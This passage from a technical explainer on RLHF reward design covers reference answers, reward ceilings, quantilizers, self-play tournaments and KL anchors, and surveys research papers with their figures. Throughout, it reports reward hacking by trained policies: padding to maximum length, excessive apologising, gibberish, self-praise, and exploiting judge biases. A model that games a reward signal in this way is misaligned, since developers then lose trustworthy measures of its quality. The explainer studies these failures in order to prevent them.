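A fixed reference can work well if it is hard enough for the policy to beat. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to be an empathetic companion. For each emotional conversation in the training data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several replies and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers kept replies rated 3 as fixed references. The policy earned an empathy reward only when a specially trained judge preferred its reply to the reference. It earned a separate reward for sounding human.

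The researchers also removed conversations that were too easy. Before training, they had the policy write several replies to each conversation and discarded the conversations where it consistently scored well against the reference. Makers of norm-referenced tests likewise drop questions that everyone answers correctly.

Such a filter can help a lot, because an overall win rate hides differences between prompts. A policy that wins 99 per cent of the time might always win on 95 per cent of prompts and win 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Comparisons on the first group yield no information, but each comparison on the second yields 0.16 units, about 16 times as much as the overall win rate would suggest. A developer who trains only on the second group can use an old reference for longer. But Zhang and colleagues used the policy to filter conversations before they trained it, so the filter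 couldn't catch conversations that became easy later.

To test whether the reference itself helped, the researchers trained the policy with a different judge, a 72-billion-parameter reward model. When the reward was the judge's raw score, the policy learned after about 3,000 training samples to write longer replies, which scored higher, and its replies grew until they hit the maximum length. When the reward was instead the probability of beating a fixed, high-quality reply, this happened only after about 4,000 samples. Replacing the probability with a plain win or loss also delayed it.

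The comparison covers only one task and one reward model, and the reference delayed the reward hacking but did not prevent it. The policy also had not clearly outgrown the model behind its references. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, and its untrained base model succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the leaders, although Gemini was also the judge.

Zhang and colleagues think that the reference helped by forcing the policy to beat a solid reply instead of exploiting a superficial feature such as length. The shape of the reward may also explain the benefit. A raw score can keep rising with every paragraph of padding. A win probability rises less and less once the reply is well ahead, and a plain win-or-loss reward stops rising once the reply has won. When the reward levels off, it no longer encourages a good policy to improve or a bad one to exploit superficial features.

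## Ceilings set on purpose to prevent reward hacking

Some developers deliberately cap the reward. They argue that a judge makes more mistakes on outputs unlike those it learned from, and that strong optimisation steers the policy towards those mistakes. The reward should therefore stop rising at the level where the judge becomes unreliable.

### Why the judge gets worse during training

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between the starting policy's outputs. Training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score outputs unlike any in its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better among the starting policy's outputs, a reward model may learn to favour length, which works for those answers but not for answers ten times as long.

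More data of the same kind may not fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, so fitting it means choosing where it will be accurate. Even with unlimited comparisons, the best fit for the starting policy's outputs is generally not the best fit for a later policy's. In a toy task, their reward model ranked actions well near the starting policy but quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose and then fell.

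*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more, its rewards rose, and training collapsed.

### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring this decline with human judges would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality, or "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

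The gold reward rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Going twice as far as the peak, which means four times the KL divergence, therefore wipes out the whole gain. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

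Random errors alone would not produce such a fall. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of every extra point of score is then real quality, so choosing higher-scoring outputs still improves quality, but by half as much as the score rises. Quality can fall only if some of the highest-scoring outputs are worse than others with lower scores. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to such failures on unfamiliar outputs.

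A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in their experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help.

Later work has examined how much the comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the quality a policy can gain, which grows roughly as

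√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reason is that comparisons can at best identify the best of the outputs they cover. The best of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million lies only about 4.9 above it. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about a quarter. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation can add little quality but can still exploit the judge's errors.

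They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest achievable gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The experiments also reweighted or selected a fixed model's outputs rather than training a policy.

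Stronger optimisation doesn't always make quality fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A developer usually can't tell from the reward which pattern applies, since the reward rises in all of them.

### Flattening the reward above a good answer

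Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a reward that flattens only at the top:

u(y) = log sigmoid(r(y) − r_ref).

Here r(y) is the reward model's score and r_ref is the score of a reference answer. They call it the log-sigmoid-centred reward.

The formula follows if the developer wants the policy to write what the anchor would write, given that the output is good. An output is good if the judge would prefer it to the reference answer. By Bayes' rule, each output's probability under the anchor should then be multiplied by its probability of being good. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the anchor's probability by e^(u/β). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of being good is sigmoid(r − r_ref), so when β is 1, the two factors match if u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref). Other values of β strengthen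 or weaken the preference for good outputs.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two outputs that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second output's probability to the first's by about ten, compared with the anchor. Training on the transformed scores raises that ratio by only 1 per cent. They doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such outputs apart, so a tenfold shift would mostly reflect noise.

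The log-sigmoid differs from the ordinary win probability in how it treats poor outputs. This table gives the extra reward for an output whose score improves by one point:

| Score relative to the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| From 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both transformations flatten at the top, but the log-sigmoid keeps almost the full reward for improving a bad output, so training concentrates on the prompts where the policy does worst.

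The reference determines where the reward starts to flatten. The reward levels off while outputs are still poor if the reference is too weak, and the transformation has no effect if it is so strong that every output falls on the straight part of the curve. Wang and colleagues recommend the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt, which they estimated from 64 sampled outputs. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference, since a polite refusal is already harmless enough.

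The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2, trained on conversations that people had judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate over the starting model than the raw reward did at every KL divergence tested. The judges were a larger reward model and a larger version of PaLM 2. The model trained on the transformed reward also relied less on two shortcuts that the raw reward encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

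A ceiling also helps when a developer adds up several rewards. Suppose one answer beats the references for both helpfulness and harmlessness 90 per cent of the time, while another beats them 45 and 99 per cent of the time. Their raw scores add up to the same total because the second answer's extreme lead in harmlessness makes up for its mediocre helpfulness. With β at 1, the transformed rewards favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

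### Using the win probability as a ceiling

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the win probability itself:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref),

averaged over one or more outputs of the starting model. They call this Preference as Reward, or PAR. It is the same formula that weakens the incentive when a policy outgrows its reference, but here the weakening is intentional. They argue that a reward should have an upper limit and should rise quickly at first, where optimisation is relatively safe, before levelling off.

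Fu and colleagues' reasons partly concern the critic, the second network in PPO, which predicts rewards. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and bad predictions lead to erratic updates. They prove an upper limit on the variance of what the critic has to predict, but with their settings the limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much, so the case for PAR depends on the experiments.

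In the main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. The reward model agreed with the labels on about 70 per cent of test pairs. They compared PAR with seven other remedies and with the raw reward, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained models against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward | Method | Length-corrected win rate |
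|---|---|---|
| Raw | Uses the reward model's score unchanged | 0.1% |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.0% |
| Reg | Regularises the reward model | 0.0% |
| Clip | Cuts off scores over one standard deviation from the running average | 0.0% |
| Meanstd | Standardises scores with the running average and spread | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid | Flattens above the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
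| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Minmax | Rescales between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | Uses the probability of beating the starting model | 70.8% |

The policy trained on raw scores lost almost every comparison to the model it started from. One such policy, asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, wrote about "adaptive aeronautical nebulae" and "sculpting celestial gardens". Another, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no comparison.

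A limit on the reward was not enough by itself. Clipping failed completely, probably because its limits depended on the running average, so they rose with the policy's scores. Minmax did nearly as well as PAR without using a reference answer. Its range can only widen as scores reach new extremes, so each further point earns less.

The log-sigmoid's 47.6 per cent is worse than Wang and colleagues' experiments would suggest, but it is not a collapse. On MT-Bench, which grades answers from 0 to 10, the policy trained with the log-sigmoid scored 4.8, compared with 4.6 for the starting model, 5.1 for PAR and 1.9 for the raw reward. Fu and colleagues used the same weak KL penalty of 0.005 for every method, whereas Wang and colleagues tried many strengths.

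PAR's advantage depended on the model and the algorithm. With PPO, the win rates of Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B eventually fell sharply under raw rewards, while PAR kept training stable. With Qwen3-4B, neither reward caused a collapse. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and on Qwen3-4B the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 84 per cent against PAR's 81. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that PAR mainly helps by steadying the critic. GRPO's standardisation may also reduce PAR's benefit, since it can undo the sigmoid's compression.

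The researchers acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best win rate a run reaches. It mostly keeps the policy near its best for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

All these models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the main measure of success was again a win rate against the starting model. A win rate of 71 per cent is a lead of only about 150 Elo points. The experiments therefore show that a ceiling can prevent a collapse, but they don't test how much it holds back a policy that is already far better than its reference. In a check on 200 examples, two of the researchers preferred PAR's answers 70 and 71.5 per cent of the time, close to the language model judge's 68.5 per cent.

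They also found that the reward model's predicted win probabilities tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became less accurate above that. The sigmoid is still fairly steep at 0.8, where a one-point increase in the reward model's score adds 0.12 to the reward, about half of what it adds at the start of training. PAR therefore keeps rewarding higher scores well into the range where the reward model is poorly calibrated.

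### Quantilizers

A ceiling on rewards works only if it is below the judge's worst errors. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed the quantilizer, a method whose guarantee holds however wrong the judge is. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base probabilities. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top tenth, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. All actions above the cut-off count as equally good, so an extreme score earns no extra reward.

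Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the argument for its safety. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so sampling from it means dividing each of its probabilities by q. All other actions get a probability of zero. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

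Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. Suppose an employee makes a mistake costing £1 million once in a million decisions, so the expected loss is £1 per decision. A 0.1-quantilizer based on that employee has an expected loss of at most £10 per decision, even if the judge mistakenly ranks the disastrous action highest. With the same ranking, an agent that always picks the top-ranked action would lose £1 million every time. The 1/β limit on how much training with quantile rewards can favour any output gives similar protection.

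If actions from the base distribution often do serious harm, a guarantee of at most ten times that harm may be unacceptable. MIRI notes that repeated decisions are also a problem. A sequence of ten actions, each chosen by a 0.1-quantilizer, can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, which matters if the harm comes from the whole sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but it assumes a form of independence between costs.

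Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a robot was meant to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximise the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. However, the quantilizers clearly outperformed simple imitation of the human demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers only approximated the method in the proof, though, because they were networks trained to imitate the best demonstrations.

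A quantilizer based on human actions can't do anything that no person would ever do. That rules out unprecedented disasters, but also unprecedented successes.

### What a ceiling costs

The obvious objection to all these methods is that they also discard real improvement. How much they discard depends on the judge's accuracy among the best outputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse a judge that ranks the starting model's outputs correctly except for the top fraction, which it ranks in reverse. Take that fraction to be a tenth, and let optimisation be so strong that the policy writes only the outputs with the highest reward. Its average output then falls at these percentiles of the starting model's outputs:

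| Judge's ranking of the top tenth | No ceiling | Reward flat across the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100th | 95th |
| Random | 95th | 95th |
| Reversed | 90th | 95th |

In this example, the ceiling improves quality only if the judge ranks the best outputs worse than random. That can happen when padding or strings of impressive words earn the highest scores, as they did with Gemma2-2B. If the judge's ranking of the best outputs is random, the ceiling doesn't change average quality, though it may still make training steadier. If the ranking is better than random, the ceiling discards useful information.

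Zhang and colleagues also consider a judge that ranks the top tenth of answers correctly but makes many mistakes on the rest. Strong optimisation against this judge still gives nearly the best possible results, so they recommend making the judge more accurate on the best answers instead of flattening the reward for them. When they refined their scoring criteria by comparing strong answers with one another, the decline in quality came much later in training.

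Another option is to penalise unfamiliar outputs rather than high scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the reward for outputs on which the reward model is uncertain, so familiar kinds of answer can still earn more as they improve. A new kind of excellent answer would still lose reward, because it is as unfamiliar to the reward model as a new kind of reward hack.

A developer can also update the reward model during training. Ackermann and colleagues refit it to the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the policy's current outputs. On summarisation, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6 to 71.7 per cent in one set of runs. However, they also moved the KL anchor, which alone raised the win rate to 67.5 per cent, so about a third of the gain came from refitting the reward model.

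A developer should raise the ceiling, by choosing a stronger reference, if the reference reaches its limit before the judge does. In that case, the policy wins nearly every comparison but the judge still ranks its outputs correctly, so the policy could safely improve further. If the judge becomes unreliable first, raising the ceiling makes reward hacking more likely. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid centred three points above the starting model's score, with the same kind of reward model as judge. The policy learned more slowly at first, because its outputs began on the flat lower part of the curve, and it began to hack the reward later in training.

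## Moving the reference along with the policy

A developer who needs a stronger reference can use the policy itself, which improves as training goes on. Two outputs from the same policy each win about half the time, so each comparison gives close to the maximum of 0.25 units of information. An output one point better than the policy's average beats an average one 73 per cent of the time, whether at the start of training or months later. This resembles renorming in educational testing, except that the norm group can change with every training step.

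### Self-play in Go

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself (self-play). It knew only the rules and started with random moves. At intervals, the newest version played 400 games against the best version so far. If it won more than 55 per cent, two standard errors above an even score, it became the new source of training games. After three days the program won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

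The rules of Go determine who has won, so a version of a Go program that keeps beating its predecessor really is better at beating it. When a judge compares two summaries, the winner is only the one the judge preferred, so a policy can beat its predecessor by padding its summaries if the judge likes padding.

Go players also respond to each other, so a stronger opponent punishes mistakes that a weaker one would let pass. Two summaries of the same post don't interact, so a stronger reference raises the level a summary has to reach but doesn't reveal where the policy's summary went wrong.

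### A random reference from the current group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied self-comparison to creative writing, mostly in Chinese. The policy was a 32-billion-parameter model with no supervised fine-tuning. The judge was a second language model trained for the purpose. Given a request and two texts, it wrote principles suited to the request, criticised both texts and scored each from 0 to 10.

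For each request, the policy wrote a group of texts, and the training program picked one at random as the reference. The judge compared the group with it. A text that beat the reference got a reward of 1, and any other text got −1. Since the reference was a random member of the group, wins and losses balanced on average, so the researchers could use these rewards without subtracting a baseline. Averaged over all possible references, a text's reward depends only on its rank in the group.

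An unusually good or bad reference gives almost every text the same reward. The researchers therefore discarded a request if the verdicts were too one-sided, meaning 13 or more agreed in a group of 16. They had first considered using the best text from the previous round as the reference, but the policy improved so much that an old text soon became too weak.

Jia and colleagues measured progress with a separate reward model that was not used in training. On 211 requests, the untrained model averaged 1.23 and the trained model, Writing-Zero, averaged 3.84. GRPO training with an ordinary reward model, which scored one text at a time, reached only 2.83, and some of the texts turned into gibberish early in that run. About 22 per cent of that policy's output explained how well its text met the request, compared with 4 per cent for Writing-Zero.

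The pairwise judge agreed with the human labels on only 57.5 per cent of creative-writing pairs, while the ordinary reward model agreed on 64.7 per cent. The less accurate judge may have produced the better policy because its errors were harder to exploit. If errors are random, a judge that is right 57.5 per cent of the time still gives the better text an average reward of 0.15. Random errors cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a systematic bias towards self-praise does not.

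The experiment changed both the judge and the training algorithm, so it can't show how much the moving reference contributed. The human evidence is also weak. Readers compared two policies trained from the same fine-tuned model, one by self-comparison and the other on single scores. They preferred the self-comparison policy 28 times and the single-score policy 18 times, and called the other 120 comparisons ties. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

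### Tournaments among the policy's own attempts

Comparing a group with a single reference divides it into winners and losers but doesn't show the order within either set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to rank the whole group in *ArenaRL*. Their policy was an 8-billion-parameter agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps. The agent planned trips in the main test of ranking methods.

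The researchers were trying to solve a problem with judges that score one attempt at a time. As a policy improves, its attempts become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. When the researchers had a judge score one group of attempts repeatedly, an attempt's score varied between repeats about as much as the scores varied between attempts. Any single round of scoring includes this random variation, so little of the spread between attempts can have reflected quality. GRPO then standardises the scores, which turns the noise into full-sized rewards.

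ArenaRL's judge reads two attempts side by side, including the reasoning and tool use, and scores both. It then repeats this with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for whichever attempt comes first. ArenaRL tested five ways of arranging the comparisons in groups of eight, then measured how often two other language models preferred the trained policy's trip plans to stored plans by strong commercial models, leaving out ties.

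| Format | How it works | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | – | 16.4% |
| One reference | Every attempt meets the same one | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Attempts with equal records meet | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Two defeats put an attempt out | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | Comparisons with one reference set the seeding for a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
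| Round robin | Every attempt meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |

The single reference was the attempt the policy produced by always choosing the most likely next word. Zhang and colleagues call it an anchor, but it is used for comparison and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Seeding matters because a random draw may pair two excellent attempts in the first round, and the loser then finishes in the bottom half.

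The seeded knockout did nearly as well as the round robin with half the comparisons, and the saving grows with group size. For 16 attempts, it needs 30 comparisons instead of 120. Its advantage over the single reference is less secure than it looks from the averages, because the whole gap came from one of the five kinds of task in the test. On that task, finding places nearby, the knockout reached 69.9 per cent and the single reference 41.3. On the other four, the knockout averaged 23.2 per cent and the single reference 24.4.

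A ranking also discards how much better one attempt is than another. ArenaRL gives the best attempt in a group a reward of 1, the worst 0 and the rest evenly spaced values in between, and then standardises these numbers. In a group of eight, first place always receives 1.53 and last place −1.53, even if all eight attempts are equally good and the judge orders them by chance. The tournament therefore removes noise only to the extent that the judge is better at comparing attempts than at scoring them.

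A later experiment suggests that it is. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the trip-planning task with several methods and the same judge. GRPO with single scores ended at 16.4 per cent, where it had begun. Writing-Zero's random reference reached 25.8 per cent from the same starting point, with the judge again seeing only the final answers. Comparing all pairs of answers reached 32.2 per cent but required 960 judgements per training step instead of 128. ArenaRL reached 35.9 per cent with 240, but its judge also saw the reasoning and its policy had skipped the initial imitation phase, so its gain over comparing all pairs may not come from the tournament.

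### Ranks without new comparisons

ArenaRL replaced scores with ranks and let the judge see two attempts together. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *From Absolute to Relative* on which change matters more. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write, using existing reward models that score one output at a time. One version kept the raw scores, and the other converted each group's scores to equally spaced rewards from 1 down to 0, as in ArenaRL. On a writing test, the conversion raised the trained policy's score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another.

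They then trained a new judge that ranks four outputs at once. With this judge, the policy scored 81.3, a large gain compared with the small one from ranks alone. The new judge was also trained on different data, so seeing the outputs together may explain only part of its advantage.

For mathematics, where a program can check the answers, Niu and colleagues kept the reward for correctness and added a bonus of at most 0.1 for rank, so a policy can learn even from groups where every answer is correct. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 65.9 per cent on eight mathematics tests, compared with 62.9 per cent for GRPO.

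The judge can also change along with the policy. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a policy compare its own attempts at repairing software. Tests first sorted the attempts into passes and failures, and in the main version the policy then ranked only the failures by how close they had come to a repair. While judging, it could read a correct repair that it hadn't seen while working. The ranking changed a reward by at most 0.15, so no failure could score higher than a pass. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.1 to 34.7 per cent. Random bonuses of the same size did not reproduce the gain. Like the rules of Go, the tests determined which attempts counted as successes, whether the judge improved or declined with the policy.

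### Moving the KL anchor

All these methods move the comparison reference, but a developer can also move the KL anchor. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) works out what happens when the developer repeatedly replaces the anchor with the current policy.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

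odds of a correct answer = anchor's odds × e^(1/β).

When that policy becomes the new anchor, the next exact update multiplies the odds by e^(1/β) again. After T updates the total factor is e^(T/β), the same as for a single update with penalty strength β/T.

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 1 per cent of the time and β is 1. One exact update raises this to 2.7 per cent, five raise it to 60 per cent and ten to 99.6 per cent. A developer who kept the original anchor and set β to 0.1 would reach 99.6 per cent in one step. In theory, then, a smaller β can achieve anything that moving the anchor can.

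Moving the anchor made a large difference in practice. Zhang and Zhang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β at 0.01. It scored 32.96 per cent across five tests with a fixed anchor and 46.58 per cent with a new anchor every 160 updates. The formula can't explain this gap, because at that β one exact update would multiply the odds by about 10⁴³, which is more than any model needs. The updates must have fallen far short of exact, and the new anchors presumably helped the training algorithm keep improving the model. GRPO scored 42.64 per cent with a fixed anchor, so a fixed anchor doesn't hold back every algorithm equally.

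Moving the anchor can compensate for a weak comparison reference if the developer knows the win probabilities. If β is 0.1 and two outputs win 99.0 and 99.6 per cent of the time, one exact update shifts their relative odds by only 6 per cent, but twenty updates with a moving anchor would multiply those odds by 3.5. An error of the same size in the estimated win probabilities would grow just as fast.

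An earlier study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), found much less benefit. It used small policies in four simulated tasks, such as controlling traffic and giving insulin. Some of its baseline methods learned a reward from preferences between the policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and used a penalty to keep the policy close to that reference. Replacing the reference after each round with the policy from the round before changed both the comparison and the penalty's anchor, but brought no substantial improvement.

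Their own method, which also compares the policy with a reference, worked about as well when the reference was a randomly initialised network. When they replaced half of these comparisons with comparisons between two runs of the current policy, early progress slowed in two tasks, although the policy eventually did better in one of them. In a third task, later performance fell.

Comparing a policy only with itself can fail, as it did for one baseline in a simulated garden. A flawed reward sent the policy to a sprinkler instead of having it water all the tomatoes. When the policy's own runs were compared, those that passed more tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler ranked higher, so the learned reward rose along that path and the policy never explored the rest of the garden.

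These results conflict with those for language models less than they seem to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used comparisons to learn a reward function, which has to be accurate for behaviour the policy has not yet tried, so varied comparisons mattered more than closely matched ones. In ArenaRL the judge already existed, and the comparisons only had to rank the policy's current attempts.

### A score that always equals one half

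The probability that output *a* beats output *b* and the probability that *b* beats *a* add up to 1. When both outputs come from the same policy, the average win rate is therefore 50 per cent, even if the policy produces only gibberish.

The moving reference drives training, but the reward stays flat whether the policy improves or collapses, so measuring progress requires a fixed standard. Writing-Zero used a separate reward model for this, and ArenaRL used stored plans by other models.

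### Preferences that run in circles

When preferences are circular, each new version of a policy can beat the last one without the policy improving.

Take three policies. A writes the most accurate answers, B the warmest and C the shortest. Suppose they rank as follows on each criterion:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Warmth | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

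In each comparison the judge uses one criterion, chosen at random from accuracy, brevity and warmth. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, so it wins two-thirds of the time. B beats C two-thirds of the time, on accuracy and warmth, and C beats A two-thirds of the time, on warmth and brevity.

A developer who starts with A and always trains the policy to beat its latest version will move to C, then to B and then back to A. Each step looks like a gain of 120 Elo points. Together, these gains imply that the final policy should beat the first 89 per cent of the time, but the two are identical, so it wins 50 per cent of the time.

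Smaller training steps don't prevent this. If the policy writes like A 40 per cent of the time and like B and C 30 per cent each, answers in C's style have the highest win rate, at 51.7 per cent. Training makes them more common until B's style does best, then A's, then C's again.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives training a target that exists even when preferences are circular. It treats the comparison as a game between two policies and looks for the policy π that does best against its most dangerous opponent π′:

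maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which in the example is a policy that writes like A, B and C a third of the time each. Its win rate against A is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, which is 1/2, and the same holds against B and C. No opponent can beat it more than half the time. This is a stronger property than a 50 per cent win rate against itself, which every policy has.

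To find such a policy, Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes two outputs and predicts which one people would prefer, without scoring either separately. At each step, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the fixed KL anchor. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium of a KL-penalized game instead of circling around it.

An equilibrium policy is only as good as the preferences it is based on. It also chooses at random whether to answer someone warmly or briefly, when it might be better to find out which that person wants.

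### How a small bias accumulates

Suppose that a judge overrates padding. An extra paragraph makes a summary 0.1 points worse, but the judge scores it 0.4 points higher. The padded summary beats the policy's current summaries 60 per cent of the time, and training makes the extra paragraph normal. A second extra paragraph then has the same advantage over the new norm.

After ten such rounds, the judge's score has risen by 4 points and real quality has fallen by 1. With a moving reference, the eleventh paragraph would again raise the win rate by 10 percentage points. If the developer had kept the first version as the reference, the policy would already be winning 98 per cent of comparisons, and the eleventh paragraph would add only 0.6 percentage points. The moving reference keeps rewarding padding for the same reason it keeps rewarding real improvement.

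Some of a judge's biases don't accumulate, because the policy can't learn to exploit them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which helped to train the judge for Writing-Zero, gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60 per cent of the time. The policy can't exploit that bias when the order is random. It can exploit a preference for length or self-praise by changing what it writes. Niu and colleagues corrected for length in their mathematics training by ranking clearly shorter correct answers above longer ones, but a developer can only correct a bias that someone has noticed.

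A fixed KL anchor limits total drift because the penalty grows as the policy moves away from it. Moving the anchor along with the policy removes that limit. Suppose the judge overrates one kind of output by 0.1 points and β is 1. One exact update makes that output about 1.1 times as likely relative to others of the same quality, and twenty updates, with the anchor moved to the new policy after each one, make it about 7.4 times as likely. A developer who moves the comparison reference therefore has a reason to leave the anchor in place, or at least to move it less often.

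### Keeping the old references

Developers can restore a common scale by saving earlier versions of the policy and comparing new versions with them. The saved versions serve the same purpose as shared questions in linked tests. If each version has been compared with the few before it, the Bradley–Terry model can place them all on one scale, provided that the judge has stayed the same.

This also reduces the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the newest policy is 2,000 Elo points ahead of the first. Measuring that lead directly, with a standard error of 20 points, would take about 7.5 million comparisons, because the first policy would win only about one in 100,000. With four saved versions spaced evenly between them, about 23,000 comparisons in total would give the same precision. DeepMind's published ratings put AlphaGo Zero 2,041 points above the program that had beaten the European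 champion in 2015, a gap too large to measure in a match of reasonable length between the two.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can't reveal a cycle, because each version in a cycle beats its predecessor. The developer also has to compare versions that are further apart. In the example with A, B and C, the step-by-step comparisons imply a win rate of 89 per cent against the starting version, but a direct comparison would show 50 per cent.

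Old versions can also be opponents in training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained against a pool that included its own past versions, partly to prevent such cycles. The drawback is that some of these games are easy wins that provide little information.

Comparing the policy with its saved versions doesn't expose a bias if the judge that trained the policy also makes the comparisons. In its trip-planning experiments, *ArenaFlow* used the language model that judged during training as one of the two judges in the final evaluation, so some of the measured gain may reflect that model's preferences. After ten rounds of padding, the biased judge would prefer the newest summaries to the first ones 98 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a judge without the bias. A few dozen comparisons by careful readers would be enough to reveal the difference.

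## Criterion-referenced rewards and their own ceilings

When a policy competes with its own latest version, its win rate stays near 50 per cent whether or not it is improving. A criterion-referenced reward doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on an opponent. A developer who gives the policy the same 1,000 problems every month can see its score rise from 20 to 60 per cent.

### A check that needs no rival

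The strongest case for absolute standards comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A program checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. This checking is mechanical, so the program doesn't need to be able to find proofs.

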